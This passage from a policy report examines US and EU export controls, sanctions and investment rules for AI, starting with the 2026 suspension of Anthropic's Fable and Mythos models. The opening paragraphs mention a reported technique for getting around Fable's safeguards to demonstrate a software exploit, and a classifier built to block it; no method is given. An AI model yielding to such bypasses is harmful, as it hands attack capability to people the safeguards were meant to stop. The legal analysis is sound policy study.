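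Anthropic later tested other models on the task in the Amazon report, including weaker models of its own and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific, and officials who had the Amazon report could check it. The administration published no technical evidence in reply.

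If Anthropic's tests are right, the letter did little to keep this ability from foreign intelligence agencies, because they could get it from a Chinese model. The government's better argument is that Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a more complete jailbreak could have given the public the abilities that Anthropic was reserving for trusted partners. But Anthropic said that nobody had found such a jailbreak, and a control based on that possibility could apply to any capable model with safeguards.

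### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos, but not on Fable. Anthropic could give Mythos to listed organisations and their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". The model with fewer safeguards was therefore the first to become available again, which makes sense if the government trusted the users more than the safeguards.

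On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day. In his letter, as quoted by 9to5Mac, Lutnick referred to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic said the filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

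### Is using a model an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its outputs and access to it.

The weights are the easiest part of a model to control. If Anthropic copied them to a data centre in Frankfurt, it would be sending an item out of the United States. If the weights are controlled, foreign employees who work directly with them probably receive controlled technology too. Ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have left the public service running but shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix its safeguards.

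A model's answer can itself be technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. The user receives the answer, so there is little doubt that something has crossed a border. But most answers contain no such information, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

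Access to a model is the hardest to fit into the law. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access to technology. A customer who types a question into Fable sees an answer, but no weights, source code or architecture. BIS's old opinions on cloud computing also favour Anthropic. So does the Remote Access Security Act, since Congress would have little need to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it.

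In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless bases the government's case on the purpose of export controls. On this reading, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. An adversary that can use a model to find flaws in American software benefits from it even if it never obtains the weights.

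The Commerce Department could also argue that access lets a rival copy the model's abilities by distillation (training another model on its answers). The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because BIS wrote that exclusion into the regulation and has written nothing similar about a model's answers. Collecting answers on a large scale may also be much easier than reverse engineering a complex program.

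Even if using a model is an export, the licence requirement's worldwide scope is a problem. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person. Officials could answer that Anthropic had no way to tell a Canadian accountant from a Chinese agent with a Canadian address. That argument supports requiring better customer checks more than it supports requiring a licence for all foreigners. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the military intelligence concern, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

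Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said section 4817 required. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one. His explanation answers the question for section 744.22, but not clearly for section 4817.

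### Why no court decided

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

The government might have won. Cremean (2026), in a law review article on the Export Control Reform Act, argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. Judges have good reason to defer to officials on whether a technology is dangerous, but less reason to defer on the meaning of "export", which Legion's case largely depended on.

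BIS's later conduct also weakens the June theory. When it restricted rented chips in November 2026, it did not declare the rental an export. If letting a foreigner use a model on an American server were already an export, it would be hard to explain why letting the same person use the server was not. The critics therefore seem to have the better argument about ordinary access, although the government has a strong case on weights.

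Although the letter was legally doubtful, Anthropic complied within hours, as most companies would when facing criminal penalties. Such a letter can also pressure developers to follow the voluntary process in a June executive order, which lets them show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that process.

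### Other ways to control a model

Lutnick had other options, though none was a perfect fit. Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026. BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule but had not rescinded it, although both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay describe it as rescinded. Enforcing the entry again would have protected the weights without affecting public access, but it would also have revived part of a Biden-era rule that the administration had condemned.

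Mayer Brown suggests code 0Y521, a temporary category for technologies that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS would have to publish a technical description, so other developers could see whether their models fell under it. This would be fairer than a private letter to one company, but to restrict ordinary customers, BIS would still have to show that using a model is an export.

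BIS could avoid that difficulty with § 744.6, which restricts what Americans may do to help foreign military intelligence. The section covers services, so it could apply to a developer that knowingly lets a Chinese military intelligence agency use its model, even if nothing leaves the United States. It would not support a ban on all foreigners using the model.

### Open-weight models

A licence requirement works only while someone controls the item. After a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies, and a letter to the developer cannot recall them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

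The clearest time to control a model is just before its developer publishes it. BIS could amend § 734.7 to require a licence for posting certain weights online, as it did for files for making guns. But a developer may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after publishing it, so BIS would need to test models before release or rely on the developer's tests.

Chips are the other obvious chokepoint. A company needs many of them to train a large model or serve it to millions of users, and existing controls cover those chips. The controls do much less to limit a small group that downloads a finished model and runs it on a few machines.

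Neither method gives the United States much control over models that Chinese developers train and publish themselves. A strict American rule might push foreign users towards those models, since they could not download an American equivalent. The case for licensing publication is therefore strongest when an American model is well ahead of every open one in some dangerous ability, and it weakens as open models catch up. The exemption in 4E091 reflected this.

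### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. In the 1990s, US export controls required a licence to post encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

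These cases only partly help model developers, because the judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code to learn how something works, and nobody learns much by reading billions of weights. A developer could reply that researchers study weights with software, and that people use models to write and to find information. The government would answer that it is regulating what a model can do, not any idea the weights express. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

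The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and bears the burden of proof. The June letter would do badly by this standard because it had no end date and no published criteria for getting a licence, and Anthropic would have had to bring any court case itself. But the letter restricted a commercial service, not the publication of weights, so a court might not have applied *Freedman*.

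### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The developer sends the model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

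According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic has often warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek have copied abilities from its models through distillation. Distillation alone is unlikely to explain a rival's progress, since a company also needs chips, data and good engineers to make use of the models' answers.

Each of the five kinds of restriction could in principle apply to distillation, but they fit it unequally well.

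| Kind | How the US could use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Item-based | Require a licence for access to a model, or for some of its answers | Access may not be an export, and most answers are not controlled technology |
| Entity-based | Put the Chinese developer on the Entity List | A listing restricts items subject to the EAR, which ordinary answers probably are not |
| Catch-all | Forbid Americans to provide access that they know will help military intelligence | Most distillation is for commercial models |
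| Financial | Block the developer, so that Americans may not sell it any service | An exemption for "informational materials" may protect some answers |
| Sectoral | Forbid Americans to provide AI services to China's AI industry | This would also cut off companies that distil nothing |

Financial sanctions have the clearest legal reach because they cover services, whether or not a model's answer is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that OFAC's sanctions on Russia already restrict certain cloud-based services. An Entity List entry could make it harder for a company to buy American hardware, but it would not clearly stop the company from asking an American model questions.

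None of these measures would identify who is querying a model. Anthropic already does not offer its models in China, but a Chinese developer can open accounts in other names or buy access through a reseller in a third country. Blocking a developer would give resellers a stronger reason to refuse its business, because they would risk sanctions themselves. The American provider would still have to notice that thousands of apparently unrelated accounts were being used for the same customer.

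## What do financial and sectoral sanctions add?

Financial sanctions can stop a Chinese AI developer from raising money in the United States, which export controls do not do. Sectoral sanctions can restrict a whole industry at once. The US government has used both heavily against Russia, but it has mostly chosen milder financial measures against large Chinese AI companies.

### Blocking and the 50 Percent Rule

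OFAC names the people and companies it has blocked in its Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. Blocking affects far more than the Americans who must obey it, because most large dollar payments pass through banks in New York. A bank in Singapore may drop a blocked customer, since losing access to dollars would cost it far more than losing one account.

Companies that appear on no list can also be blocked. Under the 50 Percent Rule, OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) replaced a 2008 version, and the main change was to add together the stakes of different blocked owners. A company is therefore blocked if two blocked persons each own 25 percent of it. BIS later borrowed this approach for its Affiliates Rule.

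The rule depends on ownership, not control. A company whose blocked founder holds 49 percent of the shares and chooses the whole board is not automatically blocked, although OFAC can still sanction it by name. The European Union also considers control when it freezes assets, so the same company's assets could be frozen in the EU but not in the United States.

OFAC has made the American rule less predictable with guidance on "sham transactions", in which blocked people move property into trusts or companies while keeping an interest in it. The law firm Davis Polk sees tension between this guidance and the 50 Percent Rule. Between 2022 and 2025 OFAC took enforcement action over a US-based trust that it considered blocked because a blocked person could direct it, although that person did not own half. A bank that only adds up shareholdings could therefore miss a blocked entity.

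In the invented sale to Malaysia, a lawyer would need to trace the owners of both the data centre and its Chinese customer. If blocked persons together owned half of the data centre, the US firm could not sell it even an ordinary laptop, so the chips' TPP would not matter. The same would be true if the firm knew it was supplying a blocked customer through the data centre.

### SenseTime and the ban on buying shares

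OFAC's list of Chinese military-industrial companies has a much narrower effect. Americans may not buy or sell a listed company's publicly traded securities, or funds and derivatives designed to give exposure to them. They can still buy its products, sell to it and make it ordinary loans. The ban starts 60 days after OFAC lists a company, and existing shareholders have a year from the listing to sell. OFAC does not apply the 50 Percent Rule here, so the ban covers a subsidiary's shares only if OFAC names the subsidiary itself.

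SenseTime, the facial recognition company, had planned to price its Hong Kong share offering on 10 December 2021. OFAC put it on the list that day, saying that a SenseTime company had developed software to identify people's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. SenseTime denied the accusations, postponed the offering and relaunched it ten days later without American buyers. It raised about $740 million, compared with $767 million at the top of its original price range. Chinese state-backed funds and other large investors had agreed in advance to buy roughly two thirds of the shares.

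The listing kept Americans from financing SenseTime but hardly reduced the amount it raised. A company with weaker ties to the Chinese government might have found it harder to replace American investors. Within a week, OFAC added eight more Chinese technology companies to the list, including SenseTime's rival Megvii.

### Which AI investments are banned or notifiable?

A ban on trading listed shares does not stop a venture capitalist from buying part of a private start-up. The investor may also bring customers, experienced managers and introductions to engineers, which a Chinese start-up could find harder to replace than money. The US outbound investment programme is meant to block this help as well as the capital.

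President Biden ordered the Treasury's outbound investment programme in August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. It covers investments in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on certain AI systems, semiconductors or quantum technologies. Unlike BIS licensing, the programme involves no case-by-case review (Congressional Research Service, *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, 2026). Investors determine for themselves whether a deal is banned, notifiable or neither, and must report a notifiable deal no later than 30 days after completing it.

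*Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a guide by the law firm Pillsbury, separates the tests for AI by purpose and by the amount of computation used in training.

| Test | Investment banned | Treasury must be notified |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The system is designed only for, or the company intends it for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | The system is designed for such a use but not covered by the ban, or is intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots |
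| Training | More than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations |

DeepSeek's V3 model shows how far apart the training thresholds are. At 40 percent of a chip's peak 16-bit speed, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported would come to:

2,800,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 = about 4 × 10^24 operations

That is 40 times the notification threshold but less than half of the general threshold for a ban. If V3 were DeepSeek's largest model, an American could therefore invest in the company but would have to notify the Treasury, as long as none of its models met the test for military, intelligence or surveillance use. A training run on a cluster of 759 H100s would pass the notification threshold in about four days and the general threshold for a ban in about 13 months.

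According to LexBlog, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, a Chinese company does not count as developing an AI system under the rule if it fine-tunes someone else's model strictly for internal, non-commercial use. Without this exception, the rule could have covered a shoe factory that adapted a chatbot to answer employees' questions.

The programme covers more than share purchases. Under the rule published by the US Treasury Department (2024), it also applies to:

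- loans that give the lender a share of profits or a seat on the board
- new factories and research centres in China that will do the restricted work
- joint ventures with Chinese companies, wherever they are
- certain investments in foreign funds that then invest in restricted Chinese companies

The programme would not cover the US firm in the hypothetical sale if it only sold servers. It could apply if the firm formed a joint venture in Malaysia with the Chinese customer to train models, even though neither the money nor the chips entered China. Investments in companies outside China can also be restricted. For example, the programme covers investment in a Singapore holding company that has a voting interest in a Chinese AI developer and gets more than half of its revenue through that developer.

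Investors can breach the rule through ignorance more easily than exporters can breach the EAR's catch-all controls. The Treasury considers what an investor could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", including by questioning the company and checking commercial databases. An investor who never asked how a model was trained may therefore be liable even if they noticed nothing suspicious.

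Publicly traded shares are exempt, as are many passive stakes of up to $2 million in investment funds. These exemptions fit a policy aimed at investors who actively help companies, but Americans can still put large sums into Chinese technology companies through the stock market. The securities ban prevents this only for companies that OFAC has named.

The US Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, far fewer than it had planned for, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In 2024 it had estimated that Americans made 318 investments a year in the three Chinese sectors, after finding an average of 106 and tripling it to allow for missing data. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate included deals that the rule might ban and others that might need no notice. The rule may have discouraged investment, investors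 may have been leaving China anyway, or some may have failed to report. The Treasury says it has been monitoring unreported deals, but the number of notifications alone cannot show which explanation matters most.

### What the December 2025 law changes

The original programme rested on an executive order, so a president could have ended it. On 18 December 2025 Congress gave it a statutory basis through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which lasts seven years. The Act extends the programme to supercomputing, other high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, and beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) also lists Venezuela, but only while the Maduro government remained in power, and the Treasury's proposed rule leaves it out.

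None of this changed investors' duties immediately. According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the Treasury has until 13 March 2027, 450 days after enactment, to issue new regulations. It published a proposal on 22 October 2026, and the public can comment until 7 December. The January 2025 rules, including the training thresholds, remain in force until the Treasury completes the new ones, which will not be retroactive.

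For AI, the proposal would replace the thresholds with a ban on investing in a covered company that develops any AI system. The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), describes the overall changes in technologies and countries as "modest". *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, reaches nearly the opposite view. The programme would keep its general structure, but Rhodium seems closer to the truth about AI. By its reading, the proposed definition includes software agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. Most Chinese technology start-ups develop something of this kind.

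Rhodium attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which has made a single training-compute threshold a poor way to identify advanced models. A flat ban is also easier for investors to apply, because an investor in a young company may be unable to verify how much computation it has used and cannot know how much it will use next year. But the ban would treat a start-up that uses AI to sort parcels the same as one that trains frontier models, even though the security case against financing the first is weak.

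The proposal would also make it harder for a company to escape the rules by moving its headquarters. Rhodium links this change to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore and received money from the American investor Benchmark Capital. The Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the deal. Under the proposal, the Treasury could consider where a company mainly operates and whether a Chinese person can direct its management, even if that person owns less than half of it.

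Two other changes would affect large companies and foreign funds. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) reports that deals otherwise requiring only a notice would become illegal if the target were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. American executives at foreign companies would themselves have to notify the Treasury of notifiable deals they knowingly direct. At present, they are only barred from directing deals that would be banned for an American investor.

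*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the proposed rule would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and continue to exclude stock purchases. A small investor could still buy shares in a publicly traded Chinese AI company unless OFAC had put the company on the securities list.

Congress authorised up to $150 million to run the programme, but at the start of 2026 the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new employees, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). A flat ban may need less technical analysis than the training thresholds do, but officials would still have to find unreported private deals.

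### Will other investors take America's place?

American business groups worry that foreign companies will take the opportunities that American companies have to give up. The Treasury considered this in 2024 but said it was very difficult to estimate how many foreign investors would replace American ones. American money seems easier to replace than the practical help that comes with it. A Chinese state fund can invest as much as a Californian venture capital firm, but it may not be able to introduce a start-up to the same engineers and customers.

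US allies have moved more slowly. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member governments to review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology made since 2021. The review was meant to find out whether there was a problem and did not ban or delay any deals. The British government can use its existing investment-screening law against some deals abroad with a UK connection. Taiwan has gone further and has for decades required government approval for investments in mainland China.

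The COINS Act requires the US government to encourage other countries to adopt similar programmes. Rhodium expects Washington to press its partners to do so through trade agreements, because otherwise an American fund might have to refuse a deal that a European fund could accept. Partners will probably agree more readily to restrict investments with a clear military purpose than to ban investment in every AI company.

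### The 2014 sanctions on Russian industries

Sectoral measures can restrict a company that has done nothing wrong, because they target its industry. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States used such measures to pressure Russia's banks and oil companies without cutting them off from the world economy.

The financial directive limited new debt for banks such as VTB, a large state-owned bank. OFAC first allowed loans of up to 90 days, then cut the limit to 30 days and, in 2017, to 14. Similar directives limited longer-term lending to energy and defence companies.

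Another directive barred Americans from providing goods, non-financial services or technology for deepwater, Arctic offshore or shale projects that could produce oil in Russia and involved the named companies. Existing oil fields could continue to operate. The aim was to make it harder for Russia to develop new production years later, much as the chip controls are meant to limit China's future computing power.

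### Chips and computers after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies imposed much broader restrictions on Russia. BIS first required licences for products in the electronics, computer and several other categories of the Commerce Control List, and soon extended the requirement to the whole list. It then added ordinary industrial goods, identified by customs code. In May 2023 it extended the controls to every product in three chapters of the US tariff schedule, which include machinery, computers, electrical equipment and scientific instruments.

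A cheap washing machine chip therefore needs a licence for export to Russia, with only limited exceptions, although it would normally need none for China. Russian forces have used such chips in missiles and drones, so performance limits like those in 3A090 would not have covered many of the chips in these weapons. These rules are legally export controls, but they restrict trade with whole industries.

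The Treasury identified technology and electronics as sectors of Russia's economy in which it could block any company. It also threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled significant business for Russia's war industries. Since September 2024 it has barred Americans from providing people in Russia with IT consulting, or with support and cloud services for business-management and industrial-design software. Wiseman and Tang report that President Trump waived sanctions on Russia in October 2026 after a diesel deal with Vladimir Putin, so companies need to check which of these restrictions still apply.

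### The EU's ban on AI services

*Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014) is the EU's main sectoral sanctions law against Russia. It began with limits on finance, dual-use goods and oil technology. The Council of the EU has since amended it in a series of "packages", and it now restricts trade in most kinds of advanced technology. Article 5n covers services to the Russian government and to companies and other bodies established in Russia.

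| Package | Date | Relevant addition |
|---|---|---|
| 12th | December 2023 | Software for managing businesses and for industrial design and manufacturing |
| 19th | October 2025 | AI, high-performance computing and quantum computing services |
| 20th | April 2026 | Cybersecurity services |

The EU introduced its AI ban on 23 October 2025 in Regulation 2025/2033 (Global Trade Alert, 2025). The ban covers access to AI models and to platforms for training, fine-tuning or running them. In January 2026 the Commission updated its published answers to questions about these services (Squire Patton Boggs, *EU Sanctions Update*, 2026). The EU later limited cybersecurity services too (European Commission, *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*).

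In July 2026 the EU agreed on a 21st package of sanctions against Russia. Xinhua's *EU agrees on 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026) describes measures on banks, crypto companies and oil trading, but none on AI. In a separate regulation, the EU has also banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine.

The EU bans the service itself, so it does not have to decide whether access to a chip or a model is an export, the question that troubled the United States in 2026. A French company is not allowed to give a Moscow engineering firm access to its model, even if the weights stay in Paris.

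The ban's effectiveness still depends on how well the provider checks its customers. The Moscow firm could open an account through a company in Kazakhstan. It could also download an open-weight model without asking any European company for a service. The regulation covers an American developer only if the developer operates through an EU company or does at least part of the business in the EU.

### How these measures compare with export controls

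| Measure | What it stops | Who must comply | How a company gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Unlicensed supply of items subject to the EAR | Anyone handling those items, anywhere | A unanimous vote of the committee, unless a department appeals |
| OFAC blocking | Nearly all dealings, and use of property | Americans, and foreigners who cause them to break the rules | OFAC removes it after a petition or a change in ownership, or a court intervenes |
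| Securities ban | Trading in its public securities | Americans | OFAC removes it from the list |
| Outbound investment programme | Certain private investments | American investors and the foreign companies they control | It stops the restricted activity, or the Treasury exempts a deal |
| EU sectoral measures | Listed goods, services and finance | EU nationals and companies, and anyone doing the business in the EU | It gets a specific exemption, or the EU changes the measure |

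Export controls can still apply to a chip after it has passed through several foreign owners, but they do not stop a company from buying products outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Blocking sanctions prohibit almost all American business with a company, but they do not stay attached to goods as they change hands. A Taiwanese supplier with no American employees, parts or dollar payments could often deal with a blocked Chinese company without violating the basic sanctions rules, but it might be blocked itself for giving that company substantial help.

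A blocked company can sometimes get sanctions lifted by changing its owners. In April 2018 OFAC blocked Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer, because of its connection to the businessman Oleg Deripaska. OFAC lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after Deripaska cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from about 70 percent to less than 45. Changing owners would not help a Russian bank that is under a sectoral measure simply because it is a large Russian bank.

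EU sectoral measures also depend on continued agreement among member governments, because the Council has usually renewed them for six months at a time and any one government can block renewal. American sanctions don't need allies' votes, so they are easier to keep in force but also easier for a president to give up in a negotiation.

### Are the chip rules on China sectoral in effect?

The US government does not describe its chip rules as sanctions on an industry, and Chinese AI companies can still sell to American customers, receive payments in dollars and buy less powerful computers.

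For advanced chipmaking, however, the rules already work much like a sectoral measure. If a Chinese factory makes advanced chips, a catch-all control covers even ordinary American supplies to it. Proving that the chips are only for hospitals would not exempt the factory, because BIS objects to the capability itself. The 2014 directive on Arctic and shale oil is a close precedent, since it was also meant to stop an industry from advancing while leaving its existing production alone.

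The rules on AI developers are less complete. They restrict the best chips and large amounts of rented computing power, but not developers' payments, office computers or ordinary software. If the Treasury adopts its proposed investment ban, American policy will become more sectoral, because the ban would apply to nearly every Chinese AI developer regardless of what its models do.

### Why Washington rarely blocks large Chinese AI companies

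The US government has considered stronger action. Reuters reported in December 2019 that the Trump administration had drawn up and then shelved a plan to put Huawei on OFAC's blocking list. The Financial Times reported in May 2022 that the Biden administration was preparing to block Hikvision, a large maker of surveillance cameras, but it did not do so that year. The Treasury chose the securities ban for SenseTime and Megvii.

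Officials have said little publicly about why they held back, so their reasons must be inferred mainly from earlier cases and the likely consequences. One likely reason is the damage to companies and customers elsewhere. When OFAC blocked Rusal, aluminium prices rose by about 30 percent within two weeks, and OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for customers to end their business with it. Blocking a Chinese technology company with thousands of foreign suppliers could cause similar problems.

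The 50 Percent Rule would also block subsidiaries that have nothing to do with AI. Tencent wholly owns Riot Games, a video game company in Los Angeles. If OFAC blocked Tencent, Riot Games would be blocked too, and its American employees and customers would need OFAC's permission to keep dealing with it. OFAC could issue general licences to protect them, but each exception would weaken the pressure on Tencent.

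China could also retaliate by cutting off rare earths or punishing American companies that obeyed the sanctions. That is a strong reason for caution during the present trade truce, when the administration has delayed even Entity List additions, a milder measure. But the United States had not blocked the largest Chinese AI companies before the truce either, so the truce cannot fully explain why they remain unblocked.

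Congress made it easier to sanction certain people and companies linked to China by giving the President specific authority to do so in the COINS Act. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the authority covers those knowingly engaged in significant operations in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors. The President does not have to use it, and IEEPA already allowed similar sanctions.

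The Treasury has been more willing to block smaller companies. In January 2025 it blocked Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, for its role in hacking American victims. Blocking a company of that size causes few problems for American investors or world markets. The decision suggests that officials hesitate to block the largest AI companies because of the economic damage it could do, not because they are unwilling to block Chinese technology companies in general.

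## How do allied countries control the same technology?

US allies mostly restrict exports of chipmaking machines, and have done much less to restrict exports of AI chips. American law already applies to an Nvidia chip after it reaches a German or Japanese buyer, so a second licence requirement from the buyer's government often adds little. But Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines, and their own governments license those exports.

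### Wassenaar without consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its lists only by consensus, which became much harder to reach after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, substantive updates to the dual-use list have largely stalled since then. At the December 2024 plenary, governments agreed on changes for intrusion software and network surveillance but not on quantum computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that the lists were updated again that year. Participants can still adjust existing entries but have had much more trouble adding new technologies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto.

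Governments responded by putting the wording that Russia had blocked into their own laws. Spain did so in 2023, and Britain, France, Canada and Japan followed in 2024. In September 2024 BIS likewise added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to its own controls, and let exporters send them without a licence to countries that had adopted matching controls.

This method gets around the veto, but the national versions came out months apart and do not always match, so a company with factories in four countries may have to check four texts. The method also leaves out Wassenaar participants such as India and Turkey, which helped decide on controls under the old process.

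### The EU's common list

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) contains the EU's dual-use rules and applies directly in every member state. Its Annex I is a common list of controlled items, and a company needs authorisation from its national authority to export any of them from the EU. The EU normally updates the annex each year to match the decisions of Wassenaar and similar groups, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar also held back the EU list.

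In 2024 the Commission's top trade official, Valdis Dombrovskis, welcomed a plan to bring the blocked controls into EU law (Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024)). The EU eventually did so through an ordinary update to its control list. Member states unanimously endorsed the new commitments on 23 May 2025, according to ChemRadar's *Update to the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items*. The Commission then added items that, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, "could not be unanimously agreed" in the international groups. These included quantum computers and more equipment for making and testing chips. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) calls the revision one of the most substantial in recent years. The new items have codes in the 500s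 to separate them from the internationally agreed entries.

The Commission's latest update took effect on 20 November 2026, the day after BIS published its remote-access rule. AEB's *Check your material master* lists the changes. Entry 3B501, for chipmaking equipment, now covers more machines for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, cleaning wafers one at a time, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind. The update also added integrated circuits to entry 3A501.

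Annex I does not include the American TPP test. Its older entry for computers, like the American formula of 2006, still counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers. It can therefore cover a server full of H100s but is poorly suited to some newer AI chips.

### The EU's catch-all clauses

Article 4 of the regulation covers unlisted goods. It keeps three older catch-alls, which, according to SIPRI, cover weapons of mass destruction, military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods.

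These clauses depend less on the exporter's judgement than the American ones do. An exporter needs an authorisation once the national authority informs it that the goods are or may be for one of these uses. If the exporter is aware of such a use, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. Member states can also require an authorisation when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion, so two EU countries can treat the same sale differently. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) collects the national measures so that exporters can check them.

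The military clause plainly covers a Russian military laboratory, but it is doubtful whether it covers a Chinese one. The regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a formal decision of the Council, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. The EU's arms embargo on China, which dates from June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, is instead a political declaration by the heads of government.

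Article 5, new in 2021, covers unlisted cyber-surveillance products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunications systems, if they may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The control again applies when the authority notifies the exporter, and an exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must report it. Governments had been reluctant to list surveillance tools that also have ordinary security uses, and SIPRI thinks the clause could help fill that gap. In October 2024, the Council of the European Union approved guidance for exporters, *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024).

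Whether an AI product is controlled depends a lot on the word "covert". Software that secretly reads a journalist's messages and ranks them with a language model is a clear case. Facial recognition at a station entrance is harder to classify, since the cameras are in plain view and the same product may open office doors.

Article 8 of the regulation also requires an authorisation for technical assistance with listed items if the items may be for one of the Article 4 uses, as Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force* explains. But these articles contain nothing like the new American control on rented computing power, and a data centre in Sweden that rents its own chips to a Chinese developer has not exported them under EU law.

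### When one member state lists an item

Article 9 lets a member state control items not listed in Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission then publishes the national list, and Article 10 lets other member states use it.

*EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the July 2026 compilation, to which three countries contributed. The Dutch list covers chipmaking equipment, including lithography, deposition, etching and measuring machines. Spain's list covers chipmaking equipment too, as well as quantum computers and surveillance systems. Finland's list is the closest in Europe to 3A090 because it covers high-performance chips, such as GPUs, and computers that contain them.

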